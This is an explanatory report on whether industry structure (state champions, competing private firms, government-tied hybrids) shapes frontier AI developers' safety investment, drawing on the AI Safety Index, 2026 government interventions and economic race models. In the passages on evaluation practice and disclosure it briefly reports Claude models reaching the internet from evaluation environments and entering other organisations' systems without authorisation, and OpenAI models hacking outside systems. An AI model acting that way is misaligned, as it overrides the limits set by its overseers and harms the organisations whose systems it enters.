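# Does industrial structure shape how much frontier AI developers invest in safety?

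## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Industrial structure is how an industry is organised: how many rivals a firm faces, who owns and funds it, and how far a government directs it. In artificial intelligence (AI), it may affect safety as well as prices and innovation. A small number of organisations train the most capable models, and the dangers that worry governments depend in part on how much these organisations do to prevent them. Those dangers include cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and systems that act outside their instructions. Prevention takes money, staff, computing power and time. The question is whether a developer devotes more of these resources to prevention as an arm of the state, as one private company competing with others, or as a private company tied to a government.

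Policy proposals already rest in part on guesses about the answer. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in all cognitive work. An essay on Lawfare replied that the broader Apollo programme would be a better model. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* sets out the safety argument for merging projects. Competing projects each have a reason to build capabilities before the others do, which may be strong enough to make them neglect safety, and merging them should reduce this rivalry. The reduction may be small, though, because teams inside a single project can also race one another. Forethought tentatively opposed centralising because it would concentrate power. That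 objection would still apply even if a single project spent far more on safety, so evidence about safety investment can inform the choice of structure but can't settle it.

Public commentators are less tentative. Spencer Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, likened AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Adam Thierer argued the opposite in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence*, describing calls for central management "in the name of safety" as a recurring feature of technological revolutions.

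Governments, meanwhile, are making choices that affect the industry's structure. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the US vice president had praised his administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. But the administration has also become more involved in the industry's safety work. In October 2026 its Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risk in cybersecurity, biosecurity and model control, and assigned an official to set up incident reporting, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Europe is trying a third arrangement, a public-private research initiative that Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) announced on 2 December. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research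 lab* puts its initial funding at over €1 billion, with a start in the second quarter of 2027. The initiative's stated aim is to rely less on American and Chinese providers, but a structure that a government chose for reasons other than safety may still help or harm safety.

### Developers and structures

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. Anthropic is a clear case because its Mythos system found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities in 2026. Other cases are less clear. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which experts grade AI companies' safety practices. It chose the companies partly from a public leaderboard of model performance on 11 April 2026. The Chinese company DeepSeek had no model in the top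 ten that day, but the Institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued investment in advanced research. DeepSeek released a new model after the cut-off.

A state-directed champion is a developer that a government owns, funds or selects, and whose priorities that government sets. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a hypothetical case in which the US government takes direct control of AGI development, and lists four priorities and seven safety features for such a project. On this view, the state would have to design safety into the project because ownership alone would not provide it.

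In a competitive private market, several privately controlled developers compete for customers, capital and a technical lead. *AISN #77*, a July 2026 newsletter (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), covered new models from three rivals: OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI, which the Index lists as xAI.

Public-private hybrids are privately controlled developers whose funding, testing or releases depend in part on a government. Hiscott and colleagues recount, for example, that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, so that its capabilities could be assessed. The government had earlier restricted access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over their cyber capabilities. So a company can compete hard for customers and still need a government's goodwill to release a product, and its structure can change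 within a year. China also has competing private companies and the United States has some government direction, so a developer's nationality doesn't determine its structure.

### What counts as investing in safety

Safety investment is the money, staff and computing power that a developer devotes to reducing harm from its models, plus any delay it accepts for that purpose. For example, the Chinese company Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute that its Safety Center has ten or more technical employees. Delay is easier to overlook. OpenAI announced the restricted preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026 and launched the model publicly on 9 July, so most customers waited thirteen days. That wait counts as safety investment even though a government asked for it. If officials make developers with government ties wait longer, a study of industrial structure should count the extra delay as an effect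 of that structure.

Three kinds of safety activity leave a public record. The first is publishing a safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, for example, sets critical capability levels for its models. If a model reaches one and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, the company "aims" to share relevant information with the authorities where that would help, which is weaker than a duty to share it.

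A system card is a document published with a model that reports its capabilities, tests and known risks. Some companies call it a model card, as Google DeepMind does for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Pre-release evaluation means testing a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour before the developer offers it to users. The assessments of GPT-5.6 before its public launch are one example. The developer's own staff, an outside firm or a government body can do the testing. A framework sets out the tests a developer promises, an evaluation carries them out, and a system card reports some of the results. A developer can do any one of these well and the others badly.

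### Four partial measures

Nobody outside a company can observe its safety investment directly. Much of it probably has no clear label inside the company either, because an engineer who makes a model more reliable may be both improving a product and reducing a hazard. Outsiders have four partial measures of safety investment: spending, disclosure, evaluation practice and commitments.

Spending is the most direct measure of investment in safety, and the hardest to find. In its 2026 survey, the Future of Life Institute asked companies roughly how many full-time technical staff worked on their safety research teams. Five companies answered the survey, and only Z.ai gave a number. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams or areas of work without counting the people in them. Even if every company had given a number, the total would mean little because the jobs are so different. Z.ai's team works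 on immediate product safety, such as stopping users from bypassing a model's restrictions, while Anthropic's list includes interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Companies also deliberately keep some spending private. They so rarely reveal what they spend to protect their model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model, that the Institute could not assess it. Spending is also an imperfect guide to results, since a large budget can fund work that prevents very little harm.

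Disclosure is much easier to collect, but it may be an unreliable guide to spending. A firm may publish a lot and spend little, since a long system card costs far less than a training run, or it may spend heavily and publish almost nothing. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has trouble telling poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they reveal. Even small omissions can be relevant. Google DeepMind told the Institute that it made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the tested version and the released one, and that the model card summary did not mention them. System cards are also unlikely to reveal more serious matters, such as executives dismissing internal safety warnings. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays a New York Times report that this happened at OpenAI months before the company's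 models began hacking outside systems.

The bias varies by country. Chinese law requires developers to file information about their algorithms and to carry out security assessments before deployment, so some of their safety work is reported to a regulator and not to the public. The Institute suggests that this may partly explain why Chinese companies have made few voluntary pledges. Anyone who compared only public documents would then treat work reported to a regulator as work not done. The size of that error is hard to estimate from public evidence, and it would also be wrong to assume that every unpublished assessment was a good one.

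Evaluation practice is harder to fake than a publication because tests take staff time and computing power, but testing can happen in private. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House has announced a framework for evaluating frontier capabilities and decided not to release it, so outsiders cannot check what the government expects of developers. Tests can also come late, even when they come before public release. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers finished their work only after a period of broad use within the company. Recent incidents show that this timing matters in practice. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation.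 A count of tests also does not show whether anyone changed a release because of the results.

Commitments are what developers say they will do. A prominent example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed. As Mascellino describes it, the accord calls for four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
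- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them.

A company that did all this would be making a real investment. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirement, and President Trump called it morally binding. Basu reads it as a formal adoption of industry self-regulation. Signing is easy, but keeping the promise can later mean losing time or customers. The Future of Life Institute found that reassuring messages from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverged from the companies' commercial conduct and their stance on legislation, and concluded that stated commitments are an unreliable proxy for practice. Commitments can also understate what a developer does, since it may take precautions it never promised.

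Using all four measures together helps, but less than one might hope, because each relies heavily on what companies choose to say about themselves. A developer that looks good on several may do so partly because it is good at producing documents.

### The AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison across developers is the AI Safety Index. Its Summer 2026 edition, the fourth, came out in July and covers nine companies: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. The Future of Life Institute wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia, so the list is not simply the nine most capable developers.

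Institute staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, each a specific practice or outcome, and sorted them into six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | What the evidence mainly concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Internal and external testing for dangerous capabilities |
| Current Harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, incidents, military use |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The content of published risk policies |
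| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling far more capable systems |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Company structure and protection for whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Technical transparency, voluntary pledges, incident reports, policy positions |

Evaluation practice fits clearly under the Index's Risk Assessment category, commitments under Safety Frameworks, and disclosure under Information Sharing, but the fourth measure, spending, has no category of its own. The closest indicator covers support for outside safety researchers, which includes funding, mentorship and access to models. The Index therefore measures visible safety practice and does not rank developers by safety budget.

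Most of the evidence came from public documents, benchmark results and news reports. The Institute emailed the companies a 35-question survey on 20 April to fill gaps. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not.

Seven reviewers then graded the companies: David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur, Stuart Russell, Robert Trager and Yi Zeng. Most are academics in machine learning or governance, and Revanur leads a group that advocates AI regulation. Each reviewer graded only the domains that suited their expertise, against absolute standards, and decided how much weight to give each indicator within a domain. The Institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score. Existential Safety, with four indicators, therefore counts for as much as Information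 Sharing, with ten. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether the reviewers agreed on a score or were widely split, and small gaps between companies deserve little weight.

Reviewers received a summary of Chinese law, local rules and technical standards for each domain, so that they would judge Chinese companies fairly and not by American habits of voluntary publication. This was sensible, but it does not make up for the missing evidence, and the Institute did not independently verify what any company told it.

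Ignoring the survey also hurts a developer's score in two ways. Reviewers have less information about the developer, and survey participation is itself one of the ten Information Sharing indicators. Another indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. Someone could agree with that call and still doubt that refusing to sign it shows low investment in safety. The Future of Life Institute campaigns as well as doing research, with projects such as the Pro-Human AI Declaration, and its choice of indicators partly reflects its own view of responsible conduct.

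The Index's cut-off date matters more than usual because so much changed in 2026. The Summer 2026 edition was still the latest at the start of December, and its grades predate the GPT-5.6 preview, the White House accord and the first meeting of the Super Intelligence Force. The Index therefore describes American developers before much of the year's growth in government involvement, and is better evidence about private competition than about the hybrid arrangement that has since developed.

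## Deciding which industrial structure a developer belongs to

Anyone who wants to compare developers by industrial structure first has to sort them. Five questions do most of the work:

1. Who owns the developer? The owner that matters is whoever can appoint and dismiss its leaders. A shareholder with 5% of the votes usually can't.
2. Who pays for its computing power? The money may come from sales, investors, a parent company or a public budget, and whoever supplies it can threaten to stop.
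3. Who can stop a release? Almost any government could ban a product in an emergency, so the power counts here only if a government has used it on the developer's models or has made its permission a routine condition of release.
4. Who are its main customers? A buyer that provides much of a developer's income can demand changes to the product.
5. How many close rivals does it have? A rival is close if customers would readily switch to its models.

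A developer with private investors still counts as a state-directed champion if a government controls its leadership and priorities. A privately controlled developer counts as a hybrid only if a government's funding, permission or purchases are important enough to change the developer's plans.

Ownership and concentration are separate dimensions. One government can back several developers, as Abu Dhabi's does with G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII), and a private company can be a monopoly. If the US government bought 5% of every leading American developer, ownership would change but the number of rivals would not. A merger between two of those developers would reduce the number of rivals but leave the industry privately owned. The distinction matters for the evidence on safety because comparing one state-owned monopolist with several private competitors could not show whether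 ownership or concentration had affected their behaviour.

### The classification in December 2026

The table gives the best fit for thirteen developers. It leaves out the number of close rivals, which is a fact about the market more than about any one developer.

| Developer | Owner or controller | Who pays for computing | Who can stop a release | Main customers | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
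| OpenAI | Non-profit foundation, Microsoft and other investors | Investors and customers | The company and, since June, the US government | Consumers and businesses | Hybrid |
| Anthropic | Private shareholders, including Amazon and Alphabet | Investors and customers | The company and, since June, the US government | Businesses | Hybrid |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, a listed company | Alphabet | The company | Google's users and cloud customers | Competitive private, close to hybrid |
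| Meta | Listed company under its founder's control | Meta's advertising business | The company | Users of its social networks | Competitive private, close to hybrid |
| xAI | Elon Musk's SpaceX | Investors and the wider group | The company | Consumers and businesses | Competitive private, close to hybrid |
| DeepSeek | Its founder, with private and state investors | Founder and investors | The company and Chinese regulators | Software developers and businesses | Hybrid |
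| Alibaba | Listed company | Alibaba's other businesses | The company and Chinese regulators | Cloud customers | Hybrid, mainly through regulation |
| Z.ai | Listed company with some state investors | Investors and customers | The company and Chinese regulators | Businesses and public bodies | Hybrid |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Government-backed research institute | Mainly public funds | Its government sponsors | Researchers | State-directed |
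| G42 | Abu Dhabi company with state and foreign investors | Owners and commercial partners | Its owners | Governments and businesses | State-directed |
| TII | Abu Dhabi government | Abu Dhabi government | Abu Dhabi government | Researchers and users of its open models | State-directed |
| Mistral | Founders and mostly private investors | Investors and customers | The company | European businesses and public bodies | Competitive private |
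| Apertus, the Swiss public model | Two federal universities and the national supercomputing centre | Swiss public funds | Those institutions | Researchers and the public | Public research, not clearly state-directed |

The entries for OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek reflect events in 2026. The others rest mostly on older facts about who founded and controls each developer, so smaller shareholdings may have changed. The customer column is the least precise.

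Some developers are hard to classify. Apertus is publicly owned and funded, but it comes from universities, which usually choose their own research priorities, so public ownership alone doesn't make it a champion. G42 has taken money from Microsoft but still counts as state-directed because the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser chairs it. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come close to the hybrid type because they signed the White House accord in September and the US government could use the same powers against them that it has used against Anthropic. xAI is perhaps the closest of the three, since its parent company sells rocket launches to the government.

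The table also shows a weakness in any comparison across structures. The Future of Life Institute did not grade Apertus or any of the three state-directed developers in its Summer 2026 Index. The developers with the most advanced models are almost all private or hybrid, so a difference in safety practice between them and a state laboratory could come from their models' capability rather than their ownership.

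### Fixed costs and the number of rivals

A frontier model is expensive to train and cheap to run. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) divides the cost into three parts: a large fixed cost for pre-training, which produces a general model from vast amounts of data; a smaller fixed cost for adapting the model to each area of use; and a low running cost for each use. If training costs *F*, each use costs *c*, and customers use the model *q* times, the average cost per use is *F*/*q* + *c*. A developer with the same training costs as a rival but twice as much use has half the training cost per use, so it can charge less or keep more of the price. It can also spread the training cost across many industries, because one model can check code, plan holidays and edit text.

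Training costs have grown quickly. The economists cite estimates that the computing power used to train Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023 cost $130 million, and that spending on computing for frontier systems had roughly tripled each year for 15 years. If training costs grow faster than revenue, the market can support fewer developers. Suppose all developers together earn *R* a year after running costs and each must spend *F* on training. At most *R*/*F* of them can cover their costs. If *F* triples while *R* only doubles, a market that could support six developers can support four.

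Korinek and Vipra call this a growing force towards natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several. They add that a developer with better internal models can use them to speed up its research and extend its lead. But they don't predict a monopoly, because expected revenue is rising too and it is unclear which will rise faster.

The market became more crowded in 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4 was the sole leader in September 2023, but by November 2024 sixteen developers had models better than the original GPT-4. xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Prices barely covered running costs, which benefited customers but left developers little money for training. Developers can keep charging such low prices only while investors fund their losses, so the fierce competition in 2024 is weak evidence about how many developers will survive.

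How many close rivals a developer has depends on what counts as close. Korinek and Vipra used a leaderboard that scores models by which of two answers people prefer. A model that scores Δ points more than another should win a share of comparisons equal to 1/(1 + 10^(−Δ/400)). In November 2024, OpenAI led with 1340 points, Anthropic was fourth with 1286, and Meta had 1267. OpenAI's model would therefore have beaten Anthropic's only 57.7% of the time and Meta's about 60%. If a close rival is one that OpenAI's model would beat at most 58% of the time, OpenAI had three. A slightly higher cut-off adds Meta and probably some Chinese companies.

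It is reasonable to count four close rivals for each large American developer in 2026, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all released competing models this year. Including developers that trail the leaders somewhat adds Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, which brings the count to seven. Either count may overstate how independent the rivals are. For example, Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and has invested in Anthropic, while Alibaba and Tencent both backed the Chinese developers Moonshot and Baichuan. A leaderboard of general preferences can also fail to show a large lead in one dangerous capability, such as finding software vulnerabilities.

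### Chinese developers and the Chinese state

A Chinese developer is not necessarily state-directed. Alibaba is a listed company that competes for cloud customers, and DeepSeek took no outside money until 2026. *Inside DeepSeek's US$7.4 billion funding raise* (Li, 2026) calls DeepSeek "China's AI champion", but that describes its standing and doesn't establish who directs it. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, put in a controlling share of that first outside funding round himself. The largest outside backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang repeatedly told investors he remained committed to building AGI.

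The opposite mistake is to see a private founder and ignore the state investors behind him. DeepSeek's second round, in October, raised 105.5 billion yuan, or nearly $16 billion. The Information obtained the details for *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding*, and a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), relays the breakdown. State investors supplied about 27% of the money, up from 2% in the first round. They included China Mobile, China Telecom and China Life, and a national AI fund put in another billion yuan. Registration records described in Yicai Global's November report, *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*, confirm that the two telecoms companies invested.

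These percentages are shares of the money raised, not of the company. The first round raised about $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion, so its investors bought at most around 15% of DeepSeek, and the state, which contributed 2% of the money, got roughly 0.3%. The state's total holding after October depends on the second round's valuation. It is probably well below the 19% of the money that state investors contributed across the two rounds, and it leaves Liang in charge.

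Even so, a company that needs this much capital has reason to keep its largest backers happy. 凤凰网 reports that DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target partway through the round, partly because the price of Nvidia's advanced chips kept rising. Rising fixed costs can therefore change who funds a developer as well as how many developers survive.

Shareholdings are only one way the state can influence a developer. Chinese law requires security assessments that give regulators a say over releases by every company in the country. State-owned companies also buy AI services, so a developer may depend on the state for income even when no public body owns its shares. Together these ties justify the hybrid label for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, but they don't show that the government sets the companies' priorities.

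### How American developers became hybrids

At the start of 2026 the large American developers fitted the competitive private type fairly well. The first serious departure from that type came in a dispute over procurement. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes the dispute in its summary of the appeals court's opinion. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept his terms, and it refused. On 3 March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

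Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the courts have split over the designations. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one as unlawful retaliation (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). After that ruling the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain, but the San Francisco judge had blocked a broader order barring military contractors from any business with Anthropic. The company has since asked the Washington court to reconsider (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*).

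In this dispute, the government pressed for fewer restrictions. Anthropic argued that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. If so, a private developer gave up billions to keep a safety restriction that its government opposed. The Pentagon also argued on safety grounds that a model with too many constraints might shut down during a military operation and cause it to fail, and the court's majority accepted this argument. Closer ties to government can therefore push a developer's safety practices in either direction.

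The Commerce Department intervened in the other direction in June. It sent a letter ordering Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those inside the United States and those employed by Anthropic. A US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg for *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic had to switch off both models for every customer to comply, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

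The case for the order is hard to assess because the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, told reporters that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry saw a factual basis for the action. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that on 26 June officials let a small group of cyber defenders use Mythos 5 again, while Fable 5 stayed offline even though Anthropic had presented it as the safer version. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, according to Miller's *Trump administration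 lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

The shutdown lasted up to eighteen days and was a real burden, but we can infer little from it about how much delay Anthropic would have chosen for safety. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, but that this order did not meet that standard.

At the government's request, OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June as a restricted preview for about 20 customers. OpenAI said it had told officials about these customers' participation, but AsiaOne describes them as approved by the administration, which would be a stronger form of control. The public release also followed the administration's approval, according to Quartz (2026). Although an executive order earlier in June had described government vetting before release as voluntary, OpenAI can't have felt entirely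 free to refuse, because the same government had forced a rival's models offline two weeks before making this request. OpenAI said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

Public ownership is the least developed of these ties. In early June President Trump said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (Tech Times, 2026) describes a proposed public wealth fund to which OpenAI would donate shares, without Anthropic's participation. Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, wanted to go further. In July *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested the government take a 5% stake in each leading company.

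A 5% government holding would not turn these companies into state-directed champions, just as the Chinese state's minority holding has not turned DeepSeek into one. The terms attached to the shares would matter more than the percentage. A passive fund that collects dividends would have little influence over safety, but a board seat or a veto over releases could give the government lasting influence.

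## Predicting safety effort from models of a race

A model of a race can show how much safety a developer would choose if it cared only about its own payoff and expected its rivals to do the same. It can predict which features of an industry raise or lower safety effort, but not how much any real company spends. Most race models predict less safety as the number of rivals grows, though for different reasons. This effect can weaken or reverse when developers know different things about each other or when the danger is great enough.

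### One race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. A team's capability, *c*, is how fast it could go with no precautions. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions don't affect these probabilities, because the losers never finish.

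A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who builds the AI, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model for firms, suggests that a firm's enmity might be low because the advantage of coming first may be modest, or because a disaster may threaten the wider economy that the firm cares about.

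Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. If μ is 10, differences in capability usually outweigh anything a team could gain by dropping its precautions. If μ is 0.1, a reckless team will usually beat a careful one.

In the simplest case nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The teams are therefore alike, so they all choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team now cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε. This has two effects:

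- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s*·*e* more to the team than letting a rival win, so the expected gain is ε·*s*·*e*/μ.
- It would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The expected loss is ε/*n*.

When the gain equals the loss, the teams are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Setting *s*·*e*/μ equal to 1/*n* gives *s* = μ/(*n*·*e*). Safety can't exceed 1, so the equilibrium level is the smaller of 1 and μ/(*n*·*e*), as Armstrong and colleagues derive.

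The number of teams affects only a team's expected loss from cutting safety. Cutting safety improves its chances of winning by the same amount whether it has one rival or seven. But a team in a crowded race rarely wins, so it rarely causes a disaster.

With μ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, teams choose full safety in a race of two, a safety level of 0.5 in a race of four, and 0.25 in a race of eight. The paper also has formulas for two other cases. In one, each team knows only its own capability, and weaker teams take bigger risks to compensate. In the other, all teams know each other's capability, and the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. The table applies all three formulas to the same values.

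| Teams | Safety if nobody knows any capability | Disaster risk in that case | Disaster risk if each team knows its own | Disaster risk if all teams know everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 50% | 68% | 61% |
| 8 | 0.25 | 75% | 80% | 78% |

Knowledge makes the race more dangerous in every row. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that assuming general ignorance was close to the truth, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. That assumption is less plausible in 2026, when public leaderboards compare released models, although developers still know little about their rivals' unreleased models.

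More teams can also make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams skip precautions, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With μ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the disaster risk is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five. Adding teams reduces the risk only when capability matters much more than risk-taking, so whether this applies to frontier AI depends on how much time developers save by skipping precautions.

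The formula also shows that merging firms may do little for safety if it makes the remaining ones more hostile. Four private companies with an enmity of 0.5 choose a safety level of 0.5. Two national champions with an enmity of 1 choose the same level, because the greater hostility cancels the benefit of having fewer teams. Shared ownership could make firms less hostile. Alphabet, for example, owns a stake in Anthropic, so it would profit to some extent even if Anthropic beat Google DeepMind.

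The formula applies only to two or more teams. In the model, a lone team wins whatever it does, so it loses nothing by taking every precaution. This makes monopolies look too safe, because a real monopolist would have to spend money on staff and computing power, and its income would be delayed. The model also has no customers, so it leaves out any reward for selling a safer product, which *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) examines.

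### Racing at a loss

In the 2013 model, a team that invests more in safety gives up only speed. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, give each firm limited resources to divide between safety and speed. Putting more into speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while putting more into safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays arrival. If the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry puts more of them into speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe once it arrives.

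The economists also find that above a critical number of firms, the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firm that reaches it, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026).

As an invented example, suppose safe AGI would earn its builder 100, every firm would lose 300 in a catastrophe, and the chance of catastrophe is 30%. A firm with no rivals wouldn't build AGI, because its expected payoff would be 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 300 = −20. Now suppose four firms are already racing. A fifth firm that stays out expects to lose 0.3 × 300 = 90, because one of the others will build AGI regardless. If it joins on equal terms without changing the risk, it has a one-in-five chance of winning a prize with an expected value of 70. That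 is worth 14, so its expected loss falls to 76. It therefore joins, as does every other firm that reasons the same way.

A race model could explain why some executives warn of catastrophe while spending billions on development. They may sincerely prefer a rule that slows everyone, since it would relieve the pressure on their own company. But they would behave much the same way if they thought the risk was small and found the warnings useful, so their behaviour is weak evidence for the model.

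Giving every firm more computing power always brings AGI closer, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. UChicago Harris reports that extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, since each can then put more into both speed and safety. In a crowded market, extra resources raise the risk. A government that subsidises computing power could therefore help or harm safety, depending on how many developers share the subsidy. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

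The economists also find that a government-sponsored project that puts safety before speed can improve outcomes in some environments, even though it adds a competitor. It offers a safer route to AGI and makes private firms more cautious. A private firm that convincingly commits to moving slowly has a similar effect, because its rivals face less pressure and slow down too.

UChicago Harris adds that Switzerland is pursuing something similar, presumably referring to the Apertus project. Apertus is unlikely to test the idea, because private developers have little reason to change their plans for a public project that trails far behind them. A project close enough to influence them would need a very large budget, and its government would have to resist using it to win the race.

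How widely the main result applies depends partly on whether its assumption of a fixed pool of resources holds. Advanced chips are scarce, so in the short run the chips a new developer gets may well be ones that existing developers would otherwise have used. Capital is less limited. It is unlikely, for instance, that all the money DeepSeek raised in October would otherwise have gone to its competitors. If each new firm brings its own resources, total spending on safety could rise even as each firm spends a smaller share of its resources on it.

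### Counting only part of the danger

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models how fast labs, each with its own computing power, would develop AI during a "takeoff period". This period starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe in the model is either a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI. Each lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety research, chooses how much to use for capability research, and uses the rest to serve customers.

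Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab reaches each level of capability knowing more about how to control its systems. But it also spends more months at each level, and every month carries some danger. Gan defines the value of a month as the net reduction in danger from one more month of delay. He measures it in cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates of danger over the whole period. A lab slows down until the value of a month falls to a threshold he calls the lab's hurdle.

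Under a rule that sets the same research share for every lab, the hurdle is the discount rate, *r*, which Gan sets at 0.25% a month. Labs racing each other have a higher hurdle for two reasons.

The hazard externality is the part of the risk from one developer's speed that falls on others. A catastrophe at any lab would destroy the business of every lab, but the lab that caused it counts only its own loss. With *N* equal labs, each counts one *N*th of the danger it adds, so it needs *N* times as much benefit before it will accept a month's delay. For three labs, the required benefit rises from 0.25% to 0.75%.

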